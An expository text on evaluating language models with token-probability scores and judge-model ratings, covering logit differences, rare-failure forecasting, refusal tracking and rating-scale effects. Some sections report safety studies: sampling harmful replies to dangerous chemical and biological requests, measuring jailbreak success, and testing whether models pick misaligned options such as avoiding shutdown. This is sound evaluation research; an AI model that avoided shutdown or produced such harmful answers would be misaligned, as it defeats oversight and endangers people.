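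The cause of a jump determines whether a continuous score can give early warning. If a model must get twenty steps right in a row, its success rate can stay near zero while the reliability of each step climbs steadily, and a developer who measures that reliability will see the improvement coming. If training either finds a method or doesn't, as in the experiments with seeds, partial scores from failed runs may give no warning, and training small models repeatedly is more informative.

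## Scores computed from a model's token probabilities

A model that gives the right answer may have come close to giving a wrong one. An evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities can measure how close it came, without a person or a judge model to grade the answer.

### From logits to a signed score

A language model calculates its token probabilities from numbers called *logits*, one for each token. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The total is the same for every token, so it cancels when an evaluator compares two answers:

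log[P(right) / P(wrong)] = logit(right) − logit(wrong)

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) applied the signed score used in the ten-item example to 192 short stories about an object that moves, for example from a box to a basket. For each of 41 models, the researchers took the log-probability of "box" as the next word and subtracted that of "basket". A positive score meant the model favoured the object's original location.

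The diabetes study added up the probabilities of every variant of an answer before taking logs, and *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) does the same with "True", "true" and "TRUE" in a system for spotting false statements about images. Pooling can change the label. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports many cases in which "B" was the most probable single token but "A" and "a" together were more probable than "B" and "b" together. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the example of one option with two variants at 0.25 each and another with a single variant at 0.40. The pooled score favours the first option, at 0.50, but a model using *greedy decoding*, which always writes the most probable token, would write the second. The better choice depends on how a product generates its answers, because the pooled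 score matches random sampling and the single most probable token matches greedy decoding.

Evaluators have to add probabilities rather than logits, because adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. For example, two variants with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.02 have a higher sum than two with probabilities of 0.20 each, but a lower product.

### The same labels with different failure rates

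If a product samples from two possible answers, a signed score of s gives the right one with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, P reduces to the pass/fail label.

In the ten-item example, Model A and version B both pass seven items under greedy decoding, where they always give their likelier answer. At temperature 1, the expected number of passes is the sum of the ten pass probabilities, which is 6.5 for Model A and 5.7 for version B, whose positive scores are half as large as Model A's. Version C passes only five items under greedy decoding, but its expected number at temperature 1 is 5.9, slightly more than version B's. Whether version B or version C is better therefore depends on how the product samples.

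When the score s is large, the probability of failure is close to e^(−s), so a one-point drop in the score multiplies the failure rate by about 2.7. If the score on a question falls from 14 to 7, a service that receives the question a million times should expect about 910 failures instead of about one. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times will probably see no failures at either score.

This conversion assumes that the product samples from all the probabilities. Many products use *top-p sampling*, which samples only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a set total probability, such as 95%. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of the numbers that models pick when given a free choice, found that a 95% limit changed the distribution only slightly, by a median total variation of 0.035. A change that small can still remove every failure that depends on one improbable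 token. If the right answer has a probability of 0.98, the wrong one never appears under a 95% limit.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. They call the chance that a query produces an unwanted behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. A single output gives only a pass/fail label. In a small test, every output may be labelled "safe" even when the queries' elicitation probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude.

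Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) often falls as a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by roughly the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives 2.67 and 1.78, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test, after a transformation that makes the power law linear.

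To test this, they generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and computed the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

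A large deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one such output is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose a misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown, in two-option questions. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and counted a prompt as a failure if the misaligned option had a probability above 0.5. The forecasts matter most when no prompt in the test crossed that line, because the labels alone then show no failures. In those cases, the forecast of how often prompts would cross it was wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, while the simpler method was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

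These forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, which is unlikely if people are looking for queries that work. Jones and colleagues also warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended use. The probability of one fixed sentence also leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer. They sample from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives an answer once in 100 tries and the original would give it once in a million, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The probability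 of an answer under either model is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With 500 samples, the method can estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000, and it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

They also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, to see how much harmful behavior is missed by testing only one greedy answer. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%, so two models with the same pass/fail result under greedy decoding differed under repeated sampling.

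A judge model classified answers as harmful or harmless, and at this scale even a very accurate judge can produce misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests with only harmless answers would get at least one flag. Its actual error rate was probably lower, since it flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. But if that rate varies between models, judge errors could account for part of the gap between them.

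Rewording a request can also greatly change its failure rate. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the worst of 25 rewordings. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for others.

### Tracking the difference between compliance and refusal

Refusals tend to use different words from compliant answers, so evaluators can use the same subtraction to track refusal while a model writes. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) listed 26 refusal terms, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot", and 21 compliance terms, such as "Sure" and "Step 1". At each token, they averaged the ten highest logits from each list and subtracted the refusal average from the compliance average.

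Park and colleagues recorded this difference for 720 responses to harmful requests, from four models under three kinds of adversarial prompt. A safety classifier called Llama Guard labelled 285 of the responses harmful. They measured how well a score separated the two groups by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen response from the other group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The average difference over the first five tokens had an AUC of 0.771. A search for refusal keywords did almost as well, at 0.748, so the main advantage of the logits is that they give a result after five tokens.

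The difference between the refusal and compliance logits worked better than either one alone. On 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt type, its average over the whole response had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal logits and 0.518 for the compliance logits. The two have a correlation of 0.979 because both move with the overall scale of the logits, which is a poor indicator of refusal. Subtracting one from the other removes this shared movement and leaves a more informative score, even though the score varies less. If the two sets of logits have equal standard deviations, that of their difference is only about a fifth as large (√(2 × 0.021) ≈ 0.2).

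Some of the advantage comes from differences in scale between models. When Park and colleagues standardised the scores within each model, the difference had an AUC of 0.806 and refusal alone had an AUC of 0.718. Over the first five tokens, one component alone did better than the difference in four of the ten combinations they list separately.

The sign of this score is a poor label. The score's average over the response was positive for 92.3% of the harmful responses, but also for 49.7% of the others. Labelling responses by sign would get 67% right, compared with 60% for calling every response harmless. Zero is a natural cut-off when a score compares the total probabilities of two answers, but not when it compares average logits over two hand-made lists, so an evaluator would have to choose a cut-off from data.

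Some of the checks used very few harmful responses. Park and colleagues tested five versions of the word lists on 60 responses from a Llama model, and the AUC of the average difference stayed between 0.964 and 0.989. The reported values are consistent with only five of the 60 responses being harmful, so relabelling one of them could change the result noticeably. In the main data, three of the 12 combinations had between three and five harmful responses. The AUC also varied widely by model, averaging 0.883 for Llama over the first five tokens but only 0.574 for Qwen, which is close to chance.

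### Option text or option letter

On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can score either the letter of each option or its text. This choice can reverse a conclusion, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) show in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. They compressed SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, to 4 bits and tested it on 2,000 questions that each pair a correct answer with an invented one. Every row below uses the same model, questions and compression.

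| What the evaluator scored | Change in accuracy after compression |
|---|---|
| Option text, average log-probability per token | +9.8 points |
| Option text, total log-probability | +0.8 points |
| Option letter, original order | −13.6 points |
| Option letter, averaged over two orders | −7.3 points |

All the changes except +0.8 were statistically significant. The first two rows differ only in how they account for length. Suppose one option has two tokens with log-probabilities of −1 each, and another has five tokens at −0.6 each. The short option has the higher total (−2 against −3), but the long one has the higher average (−0.6 against −1).

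Abbas and colleagues tested eight small models. The changes measured by text scoring and by letter scoring had a correlation of only 0.10, although noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.77. One reason is that compression changed which answer position the models preferred. Suppose a model's evidence for the right answer is worth +1 on every question, but its preference for option A is worth 1.5. Its score is then +2.5 when A is right and −0.5 when B is right, so it passes the questions where A is right and fails those where B is right. Averaging the scores over both orders of the options would cancel this constant preference. But text and letter scoring still disagreed after Abbas and colleagues averaged over every rotation of the options, so position cannot be the whole explanation.

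An error that is the same before and after compression can make a real change look smaller, but it cannot reverse the direction of the change. The reversal in the table can occur only if compression also changes the error. Using the same scoring rule for both models therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

A model's preference for particular answers can largely determine its pass/fail labels. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that one model got all 122 questions right whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Always answering "Yes" would produce exactly this pattern, although the model's overall accuracy of 49% looks like guessing.

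Luo and colleagues also tested 18 models on 2,399 questions, comparing text and letter scoring under the same prompt. The models' success depended more on which option was correct under letter scoring than under text scoring. But when the researchers relabeled the options without moving them, the models chose the same option in 57.27% of cases and the same letter in 18.86%. The letters therefore affect letter scores, but in most models the options' content or position affects them more.

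Models can be less accurate when options have descriptive names than when they are labelled with letters. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, asked models to decide which support tickets to escalate, using a rule that appeared only in the definitions of the two options. With the options named "escalate" and "hold", a version of Laya, the decision model in the earlier compression example, was right 74.2% of the time. Renaming them "A" and "B" raised this to 89.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, scored by the log-probabilities of the option names, the same change raised accuracy from 78.9% to 90.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 51.4%, because it gave the same answer to almost every ticket once the names were letters.

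Azizi and colleagues confirmed the cause in Laya by removing the option names from the text the model reads. Renaming the options then had no effect. They suggest asking the same question twice, with different option names but the same definitions, and checking whether the probabilities change. This test needs no answer key.

### When the scored token is not the answer

A logit difference does not measure how likely the model was to write either answer. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a difference of 0.4, and so do probabilities of 6 and 4 in a trillion.

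Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found an extreme case of a score computed from answers the model was very unlikely to give. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many out of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, because it answered the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. The scoring software rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and returned what looked like a normal forecast.

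Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would answer correctly (AUC 0.493). When Guo and colleagues began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.615. They recommend reporting the *option mass* (the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling) and treating a median below 0.5 as a warning.

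A score can still be useful when the option mass is low. In another test, Guo and colleagues compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" to judge whether a model's own answer to a trivia question was correct. The two words together had a median probability of at most 5 in 100 million, yet their relative probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.860. Checking the option mass can reveal a problem without an answer key, but testing whether the score still works requires known outcomes.

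Even when the model writes the scored token, that token may not determine the rest of the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made models start their solutions to mathematics problems with each of their 20 most probable first tokens. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B put nearly all its probability on one token, but it solved the problems about equally often whichever token came first. A large difference in probability between two first tokens may therefore reflect only how the model tends to phrase its answers. The first token mattered more in the base version, where accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most probable token to 55.3% with the twentieth.

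### Evidence about behaviour

A token-probability score is direct evidence about behaviour when the scored token determines the outcome. For example, a product may ask a model for one word and act on it. If the test uses the product's prompt and sampling settings, and the model gives nearly all the probability to the permitted words, the logistic formula gives the product's failure rate on that question. An evaluator can check this rate by sampling some answers and counting the failures.

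If the model writes a long answer, reasons before it replies or uses tools, the score shows only which continuation is more likely at one point. A smaller gap between "Sure" and "Sorry" after an update may still help a developer decide where to look, but it doesn't show that the finished answers have become more harmful. To use the gap as a measure of harm, the developer would first have to show that it predicts the outcomes of complete answers from the same model. Jones and colleagues ran a check of this kind by repeating some of their forecasts with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

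Evaluators outside the developing company often can't compute these scores. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's interface gave the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, but there was no equivalent for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models in the study. The top 20 consistently included the multiple-choice letters, which was enough for scoring multiple-choice answers. Park and colleagues' score needs more tokens. In a simulation with a Llama model, only 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens were in the top 20, and the resulting scores had almost no correlation with the full ones.

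Without token probabilities, an evaluator has to sample answers and count failures. If 3,000 samples contain no failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that receives the same question a million times could produce about 1,000 failures.

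## Ratings given by judge models

No single token's probability shows how good an essay, a proof or a long conversation is, so evaluators often have a judge model rate such outputs, for example from 1 to 5. The resulting continuous score is a subjective judgment and can look more precise than it is.

### The argument for pass/fail grading

hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), a page on the website of the engineer Hamel Husain, recommends starting with pass/fail labels and calls numeric ratings usually unnecessary. Its objections are that annotators disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, that they often choose middle values to avoid a hard decision, and that detecting a difference on such a scale takes a larger sample. To track gradual progress, Husain suggests separate pass/fail checks, such as whether an answer includes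 each of five expected facts.

The claim about sample size is wrong for normally distributed scores, since five well-placed grades keep 92% of the information and pass/fail labels keep at most 64%. Labels could still need fewer items if the five-point scale made raters less consistent. To cancel the scale's advantage, this inconsistency would have to raise the variance of the ratings by about 44% at a pass rate of 50% (0.92/0.64 ≈ 1.44), and more than double it at a pass rate of 84%. Husain's conclusion therefore depends on how much less consistent raters are when they use a scale.

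### How well people and judge models agree

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six judge models to rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, on subjects such as toxicity, moral choices and the quality of summaries. The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which for a single rater is

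ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means that all the variation in ratings comes from real differences between items. If one rater scores every item one point higher than the others do, the ICC falls, but an ordinary correlation does not change.

| Range | ICC of the 12 people's average | ICC of the six models' average | ICC between the two averages | Mean gap, as a share of the range |
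|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The high reliability figures for each panel are for its raters' average scores. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]. By this formula, the panel's 0.957 on the 0–5 scale implies a reliability of about 0.65 for one person, so roughly a third of the variation in that person's ratings comes from the rater or from error. Individuals do use a scale inconsistently, as Husain says, but averaging several raters removes most of the problem.

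Judge models are much less reliable on open-ended work. The six models' average had an ICC of 0.573 on summaries and 0.632 on chat answers, compared with 0.930 and 0.899 for the human raters. By the same formula, a single judge model would have a reliability of about 0.2 on these tasks, and a single person about 0.4 to 0.5.

The 0–5 scale gave the best overall agreement between people and models, but it led 0–100 by only 0.013. Agreement was higher on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for chat answers. For Gemini, changing the temperature alone moved agreement on the 0–100 scale between 0.704 and 0.784, a far larger difference than the gap between the two scales. The drop from 0–5 to 0–10 was bigger and appeared on five of the six benchmarks, but it came mostly from the six male raters. Their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751, while the women's fell from 0.831 to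 0.805, so the drop might not appear with another group of raters.

Li and colleagues did not test pass/fail grading. They also let raters use fractions on every scale, so their study compares the range of the numbers rather than how many grades there are. Their results therefore give no reason to prefer five grades to two.

### Changing only the scale

A rating can change a lot even when the judge, the text and the criteria stay the same. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. The models used 16 scales, which differed in length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points), in whether they allowed fractions, and in whether they included negative numbers. The researchers converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared pairs of scales that differed in only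 one respect.

On average, such a change moved a rating by about 0.1. With the scale divided into thirds (low, middle and high), about 20% of the texts moved to a different third. For toxicity ratings, the share was 29% to 40%, depending on what had changed. Giving the models a detailed rubric made almost no difference.

Rounding accounts for some of this movement. If ratings are spread evenly, rounding them to 0, 0.5 or 1 on a three-point scale produces an average error of 0.125. The study found that switching between fractions and whole numbers on three-point scales moved ratings by 0.146. On a 21-point scale, rounding accounts for only 0.0125, but ratings still moved by 0.078. These figures also include any difference that would appear between two runs on the same scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) accounts for this by reversing the direction of the scale and comparing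 the resulting disagreement with the disagreement between repeated ratings on an unchanged scale.

Negative numbers caused the most problems in toxicity ratings. On a scale from −5 to +5, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although it is the midpoint. When the ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, a harmless comment rated 0 becomes 0.5, and a mildly toxic one rated +2 becomes 0.7, in the top third. Jo and colleagues recommend scales that start at zero for qualities that can only be absent or present to some degree. People also reinterpret scales with negative numbers. In a 1991 study that Jo and colleagues describe, respondents used the lower half of a scale less often when its ends were labelled −5 and +5 instead of 0 and 10.

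### Do judges drift to the middle?

Judge models often use only part of a scale, though not necessarily the middle. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges' ratings span a narrower range than human labels. In one comparison, Gemini's ratings were too low by an average of 0.59 levels in the lowest band and 1.09 in the highest. This difference narrowed the range of its ratings, whereas uniform strictness would have lowered them equally in every band.

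Other judges rarely give scores at one end of the scale. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage people to form one-sided attachments to them, used two judges to score the same responses. One rarely gave a 0, even to responses that the other rated as keeping proper boundaries. Its scores averaged 1.26, compared with 0.60 for the other judge.

Some small models' ratings depend heavily on the numerical range they are asked to use. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) varied only this range and converted the results to a scale from 0 to 100. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the ratings differed by more than 50 points on average. If such ratings were turned into pass/fail labels with a cut-off, the labels would depend mostly on the choice of range.

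Husain's second objection therefore applies to judge models in a modified form. Their ratings do cluster, but where they cluster depends on the model and the prompt, so an evaluator has to look at the distribution before trusting the average.

### Equal steps

An *ordinal* scale, such as finishing positions in a race, gives only an order. An *interval* scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, also has equal steps, so the difference between 3 and 4 is the same as the difference between 4 and 5. Jo and colleagues treat rating scales as ordinal because nothing guarantees that a rater's steps are equal.

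Averaging a judge model's ratings treats the steps between grades as equal. On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean is 1 plus the sum of the pass rates at the four possible cut-offs, so each step has the same weight.

Suppose Model D gets a 4 on all ten items, while Model E gets a 5 on four and a 3 on six. Their means are 4.0 and 3.8, so D appears better. But if the step from 4 to 5 is worth twice as much as the others, a 5 should count as 6, which raises E's mean to 4.2, above D's. Both sets of numbers put the grades in the same order, and we can't tell from the ratings which spacing is right.

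The evaluator has to justify the numerical spacing between ratings unless one model does at least as well as the other at every cut-off. *QEDBENCH*, the study of mathematical proofs, sets its spacing deliberately, giving 0.9 to a proof with a small oversight, 0.75 to one with a minor isolated error, and 0.5 to one with significant flaws. This scale penalizes an oversight much less than an error. A pass rate needs no spacing, but only because it gives all the weight to one step between ratings and none to the others.

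### Averaging over the judge's own uncertainty

A judge model that writes "5" may have given "4" almost the same probability. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares using the most probable rating with using the mean of all possible ratings, weighted by probability. In the paper's example, two short stories tie because 5 is the most probable rating for both. Their means are 3.84 and 3.31, so the first story ranks higher when the mean is used.

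In one study, four judge models evaluated pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. The judges rated the responses separately, rated both together or named the better one, and did each task with and without writing out their reasoning first. A correct choice earned 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a wrong choice 0. The mean of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, scored higher than the most probable rating in 92 of 120 cases. These cases are not independent, since each model appears in 30 of them.

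The table gives the accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench when judges rated each response separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning.

| Judge | Most probable rating | Mean rating | Ties under the most probable rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from ties. GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied on 17% of the pairs, and a tie scores 50%. Its mean ratings scored 72% on those same pairs. This 22-point gain on 17% of the pairs adds 3.7 points overall, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

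With a longer scale, from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied even more often, on 20% of the pairs. But ties between mean ratings, rounded to the nearest whole number, fell from 16% on the nine-point scale to 3% on the longer one. The judges' probabilities therefore contained finer distinctions than their written ratings.

When judges wrote out their reasoning first, their probabilities usually became more concentrated, and the mean often became less accurate. Llama's accuracy using the mean was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without. The smaller judges did need reasoning to name the better of two responses. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o and three models with seven or eight billion parameters, so newer judges that always reason at length may gain less from averaging.

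Taking the mean of the distribution also requires assuming that the steps between ratings are equal. This assumption is good enough for picking the better of two responses, but the mean's success at that task doesn't show that the steps are equal.

### When the judge changes

Evaluators often replace a judge model when a newer version comes out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's rating of an item x as

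s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) contains the judge's assessments of x on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w gives the weight of each criterion, b raises or lowers the total for every item, and g turns that total into a rating. A new version of the judge is stricter or more lenient if b changes, and ranks some items differently if the weights change. If g becomes flatter, the ratings move closer together, and if g is completely flat, every item gets the same rating.

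They had old and new versions of three open models rate the same research proposals.

| Judges | Change in average rating, in standard deviations | Proposals replaced in the top 30% | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | a general shift |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (not clearly different from zero) | 39% | a different order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | a loss of spread |

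Some proposals would have left the top 30% even if the same judge had rated them again. Changing the judge's version increased that turnover by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Gemma's average rating hardly changed because two changes cancelled out. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they had rated highest. It also separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better, but even an improved judge can make new ratings incomparable with old ones.

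The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same rating but still wrote specific comments on each. When the researchers asked it to list defects without giving a rating, the number of defects it listed still separated flawed proposals from sound ones by 0.55 standard deviations. This supports Husain's advice to ask about particular faults instead of overall quality, though the comparison used only 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals. The failure was also narrow, since rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of ratings and the same model still varied its ratings when reviewing code.

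Pass/fail labels based on a fixed cut-off also change when the judge model changes. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two gave different labels to 33% of the proposals. If GPT-5.4's ratings were normally distributed and half of the proposals passed, a shift of that size alone would reduce the pass rate to 23%. Adjusting the ratings using 48 reference proposals reduced the disagreement to 19%.

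If a new judge model is only stricter or more lenient than the old one, evaluators can use reference items to correct its ratings. If it orders items differently, no conversion of the old ratings can reproduce the new order, so evaluators have to rate the old outputs again or keep the old judge. A judge that gives nearly everything the same rating is unusable for that task. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 ratings to tell these cases apart, but they chose its thresholds after seeing some of their data. The check gave a matching diagnosis for GPT and for a later pair of DeepSeek models.

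Two judges from different developers can rank models similarly but score them on different scales. In *CoMPASS*, both judges ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.98), but the highest average score was 7.1 times the lowest with the first judge and only 2.4 times with the second. Such ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which even an interval scale does not have. In one group of 24 planned tests, 22 were significant with the first judge and 12 with the second. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, also found that capable judges agreed on the broad order but used different absolute scales. It advises against mixing their scores in one leaderboard.

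### Ceilings and apparent bias

Random error can look like bias when a scale has a highest and a lowest grade. Suppose a judge model rates answers one point too high a quarter of the time and one point too low a quarter of the time. An answer that deserves a 3 still averages 3. If 5 is the highest grade, an answer that deserves a 5 can't be rated too high, so it averages 4.75. A prompt change that made the judge this erratic would therefore appear to bias it against the best answers and in favor of the worst.

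*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a study of how earlier scores influence a judge, tested whether ratings fell because they had started close to the maximum of 5. Starting there may have exaggerated the fall, but did not cause it. Across 160 combinations of model and task, ratings fell more when they had started close to the maximum, but they also fell by an average of 0.227 (95% interval 0.098 to 0.343) when they had not. After adjustment, distance from the maximum had almost no relationship with the size of the change in either direction.

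Ratings lose information when many answers receive the highest possible score. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a test so easy that about a quarter of the people answered everything correctly. Among the top fifth, the correlation between the estimated and true order was 0.28, compared with 0.55 on a harder test. Changing the statistical model did not help, because nothing in the data distinguished one perfect result from another. Similarly, if a judge model gives most answers 5 out of 5, no formula applied to the ratings can separate those answers, though a harder task or stricter criteria could.

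### Lenient judges remain lenient

Judge models still make errors when they are asked for a verdict instead of a number. In *QEDBENCH*, 48 experts and seven judge models graded more than 1,300 proofs by five models. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The next table compares three of the judges. *Leniency* is the share of the proofs failed by the experts that a judge passed.

| Judge | Pass rate | Leniency | Overall agreement with the experts |
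|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | about 79% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 74% |

The last column can be calculated from the other figures. DeepSeek's pass rate is closest to the experts', partly because its errors offset each other. It passed some proofs that the experts had failed, and it failed 12.3% of the proofs that they had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer errors in total, although its pass rate is further from the experts'.

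To test whether converting numerical grades to labels had caused the leniency, the researchers repeated the grading with strict pass/fail prompts and found the same pattern. Stricter criteria did not help either. When they told GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise advanced theorems used without proof, its correlation with the experts fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

Judge models' errors vary by subject, so a different pass mark would not fix them. Llama 4 Maverick graded proofs in combinatorics 0.36 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while DeepSeek-V3 graded complex analysis 0.14 too low. Cole found that pass/fail verdicts can hide a stretched scale, so an evaluator who keeps only verdicts has less evidence that the judge has changed.

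Llama's 74% agreement also shows why evaluators should correct for chance. A judge that passed every proof would agree with the experts 67.7% of the time without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for the judge that passes everything and about 0.28 for Llama. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and concluded that the usual check, the share of identical verdicts, overstates how well judges discriminate.

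*MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, combines Husain's separate checks with a test of the judge. A judge model decides which items on a long checklist a plan fails and quotes evidence for each. The basic score is the share of items passed. A judge qualifies only if its chance-corrected agreement with the expert majority is at least as high as the experts' average agreement with one another. It must also be good at identifying failures, which lenient judges tend to miss.

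### When both answers are defensible

Husain argues that a pass/fail question stops people from hiding their uncertainty in the middle of a scale. But it can also hide the uncertainty altogether. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic. They might all be sure that it is, and the other 40% sure that it isn't. The labels would be the same if only 20% were sure that it is toxic and the other 80% found both answers reasonable and split evenly.

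Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, showed that choosing a judge by its agreement with people's labels can lead evaluators to the wrong one when some items are ambiguous. In an invented example, 60 of 100 comments have one right answer and 40 are ambiguous, so either label is acceptable. People happen to label the ambiguous ones "not toxic". The first judge gets 50 of the clear comments right and labels all the ambiguous ones "not toxic", so it agrees with people on 90. The second judge gets all 60 clear comments right but labels the ambiguous ones "toxic", so it agrees with people on only 60. Evaluators would choose the first judge, even though it made ten real mistakes and the second made none.

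In an experiment with five commercial models and a set of online comments, the judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for ambiguity. This is the largest loss the paper reports, and it comes from one task. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. Adding "maybe" to "yes" and "no" serves the same purpose if the instructions reserve it for cases where both answers are defensible. Without that instruction, "maybe" could become the vague middle grade that Husain warns about.

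### Comparing two answers directly

Evaluators can avoid both ratings and pass marks by showing a judge two answers and asking which is better. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) compared this *pairwise* method with ratings from 0 to 5 by measuring how reliably a judge separates the systems under test.

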